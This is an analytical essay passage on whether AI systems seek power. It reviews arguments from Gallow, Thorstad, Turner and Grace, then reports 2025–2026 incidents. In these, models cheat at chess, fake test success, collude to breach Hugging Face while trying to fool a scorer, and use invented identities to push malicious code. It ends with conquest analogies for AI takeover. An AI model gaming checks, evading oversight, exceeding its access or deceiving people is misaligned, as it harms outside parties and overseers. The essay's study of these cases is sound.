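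In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that an AI would benefit from having power and resources, and that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. The second depends on what the AI would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives. Gallow uses himself as an example. He would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take, and he would probably fail.

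Some people have replied to Gallow that these costs would be much lower for a superintelligence. He answers that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the AI's desires, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't entitle us to do. He is right that we can't assume an AI would be indifferent to the work involved. But whatever an AI wants, it loses less time if it is faster and fails less often if it is more skilful. In the coffee example, if the cost of resisting fell from 0.05 to 0.001, a robot with a better than 99.1 per cent chance of success would have a reason to resist even a 1 per cent chance of shutdown.

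Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

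Thorstad thinks the argument for existential risk needs the last of these claims, but its defenders mostly argue for the weaker ones. He has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

Suppose the coffee robot also dislikes what resisting would do to people, and let d be the strength of that dislike, measured in the same units as the errand. The robot then resists only if q(1 − c) − d > 1 − s. With the original 0.3 chance of shutdown and a cost of 0.05, a robot certain to win gains 0.95 − 0.7 = 0.25 by resisting, before subtracting d, so any d above 0.25 stops it.

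An AI doesn't need perfect values to have a large enough d. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad's later paper, mentions an AI that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea, which makes it misaligned but hardly dangerous. A dangerous AI's values would have to be much further off. It might place far too little weight on the harm of disempowering people, or it might value its goal so highly that the goal outweighed even a harm it took seriously. Either fault would make d too small in the inequality.

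Such scruples probably protect better against catastrophe than against minor acts of resistance. Disempowering humanity is so bad that an AI could considerably underestimate the harm and still refuse. Locking a supervisor out of a room for ten minutes does little harm, so an AI with fairly decent values might do it to finish a job.

Whether real systems have such scruples is an empirical question. Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives every person tumours because that is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad told GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would do this. It refused, and wrote that its goal was to save lives and prevent suffering. This is decent evidence that a language model does not treat an ordinary instruction as a goal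 to pursue by any means. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do in the middle of a long task, when the harm was smaller and nobody had pointed it out.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that power-seeking is typical of agents in general. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). It studies agents in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent cares about later rewards compared with earlier ones. The agent is optimal, meaning it always follows the best plan for its reward function.

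Turner and colleagues define the power of a state x as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

POWER(x, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(x, γ) − R(x)]

V\* is the greatest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from x. The formula subtracts R(x), the reward of x, because the agent is already in x and can't change that. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit when the agent is very patient. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

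The theorems depend on a symmetry condition. Suppose an agent can enter a room on the left or a room on the right and can't come back. The room on the right offers everything the left one does, and something more. More exactly, swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every course of action available on the left into one available on the right. Turner and colleagues prove that going right is then optimal for "most" reward functions, and that it leads to more power for most of them.

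"Most" has an unusual meaning here. Reassigning any reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way produces at least as many functions that favour going right as favour going left. This result counts rearrangements and does not measure how often engineers would produce each one.

A small example shows why shutdown is the best outcome under only a minority of possible reward functions. Suppose an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward has to settle permanently in one of three states: off, in the kitchen or in the garden. The rewards are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Being off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the other four give the agent a reason to stay on. With a thousand states instead of three, being off would have the highest reward in only one order in a thousand. Similarly, Turner and colleagues show that most reward functions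 give a player of the video game Pac-Man a reason not to die straight away, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real score, because death leads to a single final screen while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings open.

This result about shutdown applies to agents that care about the long run. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no general reason to prefer the room with more options, and if the rewards are random, it is equally likely to go either way. The more powerful position is also not always the better one to aim for. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small environment with random rewards in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3. The move that leads to more power is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

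Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking disempowers other agents. Their proofs cover only optimal agents in finite worlds, while real systems are rarely optimal and seldom observe their surroundings fully, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over to such systems.

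### Does it matter what most goals favour?

Thorstad objects that "power" in these theorems just means being well placed to achieve one's goals. An agent that wanted to save the whales or benefit humanity would seek power in this sense. The theorems might explain why an AI bent on disempowering people would resist shutdown, but they don't show that an AI is likely to have that aim.

He also suggests a way around the result: replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Each state in Dreamland is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available in the rest of the world, and by the theorem most reward functions now favour entering it. If this argument is accepted, it provides an easy way to make AI safe. One could object that a sensible agent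 would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but that means giving up the method of counting states, on which the proof that most agents avoid shutdown depends.

I think this succeeds against the general claim about most reward functions, but it does not refute Omohundro's original argument. There is no coffee in Dreamland, so a robot told to fetch some will stay out, however many states Dreamland contains. It avoids being switched off for the same reason, because it could not fetch coffee then either.

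Thorstad's other main objection is that counting rearranged goals doesn't show which goals an actual agent is likely to have. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts gives someone who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, without making him much more likely to commit one. Similarly, designers choose and train an AI's goals with some care, so a count that ignores their choices is little evidence of what they will produce.

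Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they suspect that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In an online discussion of the theorems, Elstner accepts that they concern a collection of possible agents, and points to later work by Victoria Krakovna that extends them towards particular trained agents. It is reasonable to treat the theorems as a warning against assuming that an arbitrary goal is harmless, but how likely a trained system is to have a harmful goal depends on its training.

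Gallow takes the idea of an arbitrary goal more literally than Turner and colleagues do. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. No outcome is favoured in advance, and how much Sia likes one possible world has no bearing on how much she likes any other. In a one-off choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either one. If the choice is between calculating the digits of pi and seizing the world's computers, being rational makes her no more likely to seize the computers.

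With three or more actions available, Gallow finds a slight bias towards those that leave less to chance, though in realistic decisions each action still has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen when there are three and 12.5 per cent when there are four. When Sia makes a series of choices, he also finds biases towards keeping her present desires and towards actions that leave her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. The preference for more choices is less alarming than it sounds, because having many options makes the future harder to predict, which conflicts with the bias towards leaving less to chance. When asked which of these two biases would be stronger in a particular case, Gallow said he had no idea.

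The weak point in Gallow's argument is the assumption that how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much she likes another. Real goals don't work this way. An agent that wants coffee delivered likes millions of worlds that differ in irrelevant details, and nearly all of them contain something in working order that can carry a cup. But Gallow's result does show that we can infer little from rationality alone. To predict that an AI will seek power, we need to know something about what it wants, which the instrumental convergence thesis was supposed to make unnecessary.

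His finding on the preservation of desires matters because people can oppose an AI by retraining it as well as by switching it off. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because dropping a goal isn't in itself a failure to take the means to it. The obvious reply is that an AI, like Häggström's paperclip maximiser, would judge a change of goal by the goal it still had when deciding.

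### Systems that only half pursue their goals

All of these arguments treat an AI as something that consistently maximises a quantity. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) doubts that useful AI has to be like this. Grace describes a range of systems that all keep a room at 68 degrees. The range runs from a thermostat, to a thermostat that also controls the windows, to a system that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all for the sake of the temperature. Only systems near the far end of this range have a reason to take over the world.

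Nothing that physically exists can maximise utility perfectly, because that would take too much computation. Grace calls everything short of this a pseudo-agent, including human beings. She thinks there may be many "weak pseudo-agents", which make a desired result much more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. For example, a household robot could run on a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It might tidy the house very reliably but not resist being switched off, because none of its rules covered that.

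Omohundro argued that competition and self-improvement would push such systems towards full consistency. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its fuel, so it has a reason to repair its preferences. Grace agrees that there is some such pressure, but doubts that it reliably leads to a consistent maximiser. She imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, but its preferences are still circular.

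Buyers may not want maximisers either. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. If maximisers tend to cause damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers will notice the minor cases and buy less single-minded systems. Grace concedes that this market would probably still produce more agency than is good for society, since some of the damage falls on people who aren't customers.

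Grace's argument is strongest against the idea that any goal-directed system must want to control everything. It gives less reason to think that weakly goal-directed systems are safe. Grace says that people, who are only pseudo-agents, are enough like maximisers to be alarming. Carlsmith deliberately avoids relying on utility maximisation. The systems he worries about outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, and they make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is reasonably accurate about what gaining and keeping power would achieve. Many ambitious people plan this way without being consistent about anything. Grace also imagined in 2022 that demand might remain mostly for systems that turn one input into one output, such as a text or a picture. Companies have since worked hard on agents that carry out long tasks. Such an agent has to find ways round unexpected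 problems to be useful, so the household robot's list of rules is a poor model of it.

### One obstacle or a lasting contest

How long a goal takes also affects what an AI has reason to do about opposition. Gallow considers an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Building advanced technology or hoarding resources would be irrational for it, because that would delay the milk. Grace makes the same point about a person who cares most about winning their current timed chess game. They shouldn't use the time to get rich and invest in better chess-playing.

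An AI with a limited goal, such as putting milk from a shop in the fridge, may still have a reason to get past obstacles. If the shop's front door is locked, it might try the back, and if someone reaches for its off switch, it might dodge. But it doesn't need to defeat the shopkeeper or permanently prevent people from switching it off, because once the milk is in the fridge, nothing they do to the AI affects whether it has met its goal.

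A risk too small to act on during one errand can become a strong reason to act when it recurs. Suppose a job takes 100 days and is worth 1 only when finished, and each day there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will switch the AI off permanently. Guarding against a single day's risk isn't worth giving up 0.05. But the AI's chance of lasting all 100 days is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If it could end the risk permanently on the first day, again by giving up 0.05, it would have a reason to try with any chance of success above 0.37/0.95, or about 0.39.

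In a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014), Omohundro writes that a chess robot that expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it will have reason to stop him permanently. Stopping him permanently is much harder than dodging him once, so the AI will usually be less likely to succeed, and it may first have to acquire money, allies or control of its own power supply.

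Getting past one obstacle can also create lasting opposition. People who catch an AI disabling its off-switch will probably try much harder to turn it off. This hardly matters to a system that will finish in ten minutes, but a system with months of work left has to take it into account. A short task may therefore give an AI more reason than a long one to risk a small evasion, but far less reason to seek power over the people who might punish it.

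Some ordinary goals can never be completed. Grace mentions an AI whose sole objective is to maximise a company's revenue. It might serve the company well until it had gathered enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. Because there is always more revenue to earn, the AI would have a continuing reason to overcome regulators who could stand in its way.

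## What have existing AI systems done when something stood in their way?

Omohundro's chess robot and Russell's coffee-fetching robot were imaginary. Since 2025, researchers have been able to study real cases in which language models with narrow goals tried to get around obstacles in ways nobody had asked for.

### A losing game of chess

In early 2025 Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish, of the AI safety group Palisade Research, told seven leading language models to win against a chess engine that played better than the models did. TIME (2025) reported that some models, when they were losing, hacked the game so that the engine forfeited.

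The researchers ran hundreds of games with each model between 10 January and 13 February. *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (Schneier, 2025) quotes TIME's report that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 per cent. These figures include failed attempts. They were the only two models that tried to cheat without a hint from the researchers. In one successful attempt, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly", and altered the record of the position so that the engine resigned.

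The engine was the better chess player, but it lost because its frame included only the chess game, while o1-preview's frame also included the computer running the game. By Müller and Cannon's standard, o1-preview had enough general intelligence to cheat, though it couldn't play well enough to win fairly.

OpenAI's newer reasoning models did not hack their opponents, but TIME found it unclear whether the company had blocked only this kind of cheating or had made its models less deceptive in general. Later evidence suggests that any improvement was narrow. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of models doing the work of a computer administrator, found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini were both inclined to fake success. GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to set up a server, then deleted the script that would have tested it. GPT-5-mini couldn't build a database program, so it read the test and wrote a dummy program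 that produced the outputs it required.

The chess study drew objections almost at once, according to Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*. One possible objection is that the models had instructions to win but none to win fairly, and in its own note o1-preview seems to be looking for a loophole in them. A person asked to win at chess would assume the rules applied, so a model that doesn't is unreliable, but it may have misread its instructions rather than defied them.

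The same question came up over another 2025 Palisade finding, that some models interfered with their shutdown mechanism during a task. Researchers at Google DeepMind attributed this to ambiguous instructions, saying the models had to guess whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority.

If the DeepMind researchers are right, the experiment shows how models rank conflicting orders and isn't evidence that they want to survive. But a system that puts its task above shutdown whenever its instructions are ambiguous would still resist some shutdowns, because people often give ambiguous instructions. If ambiguity is the whole cause, clearer wording should fix the problem. An incident in July 2026 is much harder to explain by ambiguity.

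### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well its models could hack in an evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were told that any other approach was not allowed and would count as a failure. Hundreds of them instead broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

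OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, each published an account on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. When they write that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, their evidence is usually this text.

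Many of the agents were given an impossible task. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into through the intended weakness. OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents also had no authorised access to the internet, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to use an internal service they shared as a message board, and METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents already using the message board some hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

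The agents got past the security of two technology companies but did not get what they were after, which was a way to pass impossible tasks. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving anything, and they could have earned perfect scores by submitting them. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, which led them to expect a scorer that would examine the record of each agent's work and reject a flag obtained improperly. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. OpenAI reports that they did it all "for no improvement on evaluation score".

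The agents' abilities were uneven. They found previously unknown weaknesses in other companies' software but were wrong about the most important fact in their own situation. Their coordination was uneven too. They developed rules for reserving a job or vetoing a plan, but one agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

### What the agents were after

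According to early reports, the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) described them searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR reached a different view of the main motive after examining 100 agents that joined when recruitment was at its peak and recording every reason each one gave.

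| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 per cent were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. METR adds that these two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI still calls looking up solutions a primary driver of the incident. The motive matters because studying the scorer in order to deceive it is closer to an attempt to defeat oversight than copying an answer, which is ordinary cheating.

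METR's numbers may be inaccurate. AI systems did most of the classifying because the records were far too long for three people to read, and METR had no time to check the results closely. The model that did this work, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. METR did not notice the model lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

The table also shows that two thirds of these agents expressed a broad interest in infrastructure or credentials. In his work on instrumental convergence, Bostrom expected agents to seek general-purpose resources like these. Many of the agents had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help with their task, but they hoped to find something useful to share with the others.

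The agents were less protective of their own survival than the AIs in the theory's usual examples. They repeatedly volunteered for experiments that could end their own run or make their own task unwinnable, to get information for the other agents. One agreed to stop even though it had a large computing budget left, reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero" because it thought it had spoiled its chances by seeing a flag in an improper way. That decision fits the logic of instrumental goals, but the agents also gave weight to each other's success, which the simple examples leave out. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, and it thinks the effects of this training spread to settings where nobody wanted collaboration.

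Another agent made much the same calculation as the coffee robot. It had prepared an experiment on the scorer, then estimated that the experiment had a more than 10 per cent chance of ruining its own task and would be useful only if the flags didn't work, which it thought less than 5 per cent likely. It deleted the experiment minutes before submitting its answer.

### Scruples that rarely held

Ambiguous instructions cannot explain much of this behaviour. METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised they were doing something unintended, and found no case where an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

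Scruples did restrain some agents. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept its stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked permission to send a researcher a polite but misleading email from a hacked computer, requesting access to a dataset. The agent that replied rejected the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. The third agent complied, though both had been willing to use the hacked computer.

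METR searched its records for agents that considered telling a human what was going on and found only three to six. None of them told a human. Some thought it wasn't their job, some saw no way to do it, and some reported their concerns to the message board instead.

The agents at OpenAI faced a smaller harm than Thorstad's GPT-4o did. They were also several days into a hard task, and hundreds of others were already taking part. In terms of the coffee example, they somewhat disliked what they were doing, but usually not enough to change their decision.

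### What ended the attack

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was. Activity had already fallen considerably when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of these agents assumed the loss of access was a temporary fault and decided to wait.

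OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. By then, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had earlier failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service they had been misusing, but its incident leaders did not realize that the agents had been cooperating. Testing resumed on 7 July. The agents' success is therefore as much evidence of inattentive opposition as of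 their own ability.

### Was it a freak event?

OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario", caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for very long periods, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals. It also points out that the models lacked the safeguards its customers get. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software used in its commercial coding product cut the tendency to attack outside systems by more than a factor of 100. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

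Good evidence supports the first part of this explanation. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason.

But impossible tasks are where the expected-utility model predicts rule-breaking, because an agent that is bound to fail within the rules has little to lose by breaking them. OpenAI's explanation therefore identifies a situation in which an agent's goal gives it a reason to break the rules, rather than a different reason for breaking them.

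Agents also face impossible tasks outside hacking tests. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete. The task depended on online documents, but the agent had no internet access, so it tried and failed to break into the internal service that stood between it and the internet. Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, which offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, took full control of the machine and changed the time. These goals are much more ordinary than hacking, and attacking a server to fill in a spreadsheet is a bigger departure from the assigned task than hacking a different program during a hacking test.

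A different explanation is that the agents attacked things out of habit, with little reasoning about means and ends, because attacking things had been rewarded. The agent that changed the time received a reward for it in training, and OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the prototype. This explanation is probably partly right, but a mere habit should fail when people change the situation. When OpenAI wiped the message board in early July, agents built a new one by a different method within about a day of being restarted. Training seems to have reinforced a general readiness to look for ways around obstacles, which is more useful to an agent than any particular trick.

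### A person who said no

The agents at OpenAI rarely reasoned about human opponents. Almost all their attempts at concealment were aimed at the automatic scorer and automatic security checks. In a smaller incident that July, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent came into direct conflict with a person.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules. AISI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and given the agents internet access, so no agent had to escape from anything to reach the outside world.

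AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

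That agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, but the project's maintainer had to approve the code first. The agent researched the maintainers and used several invented identities to press for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who also suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment, so it did no damage. On 28 July, three days after the activity began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving the system and ended every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world, but it thinks that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and only because somebody was alert.

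AISI offers several explanations that make the agent's behaviour seem less alarming. Nobody had told it not to deceive people or use the internet in this way, so the complaint about unclear instructions is stronger here than in the Hugging Face case. Impossible tasks probably encouraged rule-breaking again, although in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI also cannot yet tell how far the agent thought the situation was fictional. If it took the maintainer for a character in an exercise, it would have had much less reason to hold back, but the deception, if successful, would have harmed the maintainer just as much.

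### How strong was the opposition?

Most runs went as their designers intended, including 112 of AISI's 122. Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched attacked Hugging Face, but that total includes agents that had solvable tasks or never found the message board. Agents that found the board and were still running when the attack began normally took part. A low overall rate may partly reflect how rarely agents come across an opportunity.

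Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two independent testing bodies had found advanced models trying to compromise outside systems in July, sometimes successfully. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst. Until that happens, the known cases will come mainly from organisations that looked for them and chose to publish. Many also come from hacking tests with the safeguards turned off, where one would expect the most hacking.

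Even so, these cases show fairly clearly that an AI does not need superintelligence to get past a human safeguard in pursuit of a narrow goal. The systems that did so included one that played chess poorly and a large group of agents that misunderstood the test they were taking.

All of these successes belong to the least serious of the four outcomes, getting past a particular safeguard. The agents ran on computers owned by the organisations testing them, and an agent could not continue once someone or something ended its run. Some passed on notes so that successors could continue their projects, but the successors all ran on the same company's machines. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days. None of the agents had to defend its gains against people who knew about the attack and were determined to undo it.

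The systems also faced little opposition. OpenAI's staff were not watching closely, and the chess engine could not detect that anything was wrong. When people did act, they won quickly. Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, AISI ended its runs within an hour, and the maintainer rejected the code even though invented people had spoken up for it.

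## How much cleverness does it take to beat an opponent with more resources?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did well only until people noticed them. An AI in open conflict with humanity would face opponents who knew about it and had far more money, land, weapons and legal authority. Weaker sides sometimes win such conflicts, and the winners' abilities have ranged from no intelligence at all to superhuman skill.

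### Smallpox and emus

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century alone, without a plan of any kind. All it did was replicate. If every infected person infects three others, a single case leads to about 3.5 billion new ones in the 20th round of infection (3^20), as long as nobody is immune. As people recover or die, each case infects fewer others:

new infections per case = R₀ × s

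Here R₀ is the number of people one case would infect if everybody were susceptible, and s is the share of people who still are. When R₀ is 3, the epidemic starts to shrink once s falls below a third. It usually dies out before infecting everyone, and many of those it infects survive. A natural epidemic can therefore cause mass casualties much more easily than extinction.

Replication was enough for smallpox to beat people only while they didn't know how to stop it. By 1980 vaccination teams had eradicated the virus, largely by tracing cases and vaccinating the people around them. The virus could mutate, but it couldn't work out what the teams were doing and avoid them.

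In a 2016 talk against fears of superintelligence, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski used emus to argue that the more intelligent side can lose. In 1932, farmers in Western Australia asked the government for help against some 20,000 emus that were ruining their wheat. The army sent a major and two soldiers with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. The emus scattered when the shooting started and outran a gun mounted on a truck. In the first week, the soldiers fired about 2,500 rounds and killed between 50 and 500 birds, depending on the account. After a second attempt, which ended in December, the major claimed 986 kills from 9,860 rounds. That is exactly ten rounds per bird, which looks more like an estimate than a count. He thought another 2,500 birds had died of their wounds, which would still mean that about four in five emus survived.

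The emus that Cegłowski jokingly credited with guerrilla tactics survived the 1932 cull because they were fast, they scattered, and Australia committed only three men to the job. When the government relied on bounties instead, hunters claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934. Settlers had already helped to wipe out the smaller emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island in the nineteenth century. So the 1932 cull shows that an intelligent side can fail if it makes little effort and chooses a poor method, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when that side keeps trying.

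In a conflict with an AI, spreading out might save people from extinction, but it wouldn't keep them in charge, just as it helped the emus survive the cull without giving them any control over Australia.

### The conquistadors

Small human forces have sometimes taken control of much larger societies. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a June 2020 talk based on his essays on the subject, Daniel Kokotajlo used such cases to argue against a simple model of military takeover, in which taking over the world requires more power than everyone else combined.

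Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro led 168 men into the Inca empire and captured its emperor in November 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean trade. Kokotajlo considers Afonso's plan complete by 1513, which is generous because Afonso attacked Aden that year and failed to take it.

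The invaders had steel armour, horses and gunpowder, but Kokotajlo doubts that technology is enough to explain their victories. The armoured men could still be killed, gunpowder was scarce, and Afonso's enemies had weapons much like his own. Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did.

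Kokotajlo thinks they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic cunning that the invaders had acquired through experience. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had spent about a century taking ports and building forts around Africa. The invaders knew when they could get away with breaking their word. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with a tiny fraction of its resources and only moderately better technology and diplomacy. An AI might therefore do the same without miraculous weapons or irresistible powers of persuasion. For example, it might advise one human faction in a war against others and end up the real ruler.

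One objection is that the forces were not so small. By Kokotajlo's own account, about 98 per cent of Cortés's army were native allies. A large coalition of the Aztecs' enemies defeated them, and the Spanish ended up in control of that coalition. It is also hard to know how much of this was due to Spanish cunning, since the Spanish wrote so much of the record. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, warns that their letters and memoirs recast the conquest as a just war and made the native people seem childlike.

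This changes Kokotajlo's argument more than it refutes it, because recruiting an opponent's enemies is part of the skill he describes. The British victory at Plassey in Bengal in 1757 also depended on an enemy commander, Mir Jafar, changing sides. But an invader can exploit divisions only where they exist. Cortés's allies presumably had their own plans, and they might have stopped helping him if they had foreseen the result.

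Other critics give most of the credit to disease. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520, before the final siege. An epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor's father, which led to the civil war that was ending when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that disease didn't help Afonso, and that even if it had destroyed 90 per cent of the American empires' strength, the odds against an invader would only have fallen from 10,000 to one to 1,000 to one. A critic answered that a society that loses nine tenths of its people also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by much more than nine tenths. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. Much of the dying came after the conquests, so 90 per cent is probably too high for the time when either empire fell. But both were in serious disorder, so the limit seems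 worth keeping.

Kokotajlo also considers whether he has picked only the successes. He thinks three such conquests from one small region within a few decades are too many for coincidence, and he says the conquistadors did not have many failures. But Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four reached Mexico alive. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback and stayed independent for as long as Spain ruled the rest of the country. In the 1850s Japan faced Western powers with much better weapons and avoided conquest by modernising. Weaker forces did best against opponents who were divided and had no time to learn.

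The Spanish were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, so their success is good evidence that a conquest against long odds doesn't require superhuman intelligence. But we can't use it to estimate how much an advantage in intelligence would help. No AI has Pizarro's practical experience of conquest. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this, which is possible, but we can't establish it from his cases.

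### Chess with missing pieces

Chess allows a direct test of skill against resources, because the stronger player can start with fewer pieces. Several versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, play people online this way.

Chess ratings predict results. If a human has rating H and an engine has rating L, the engine's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − L)/400))

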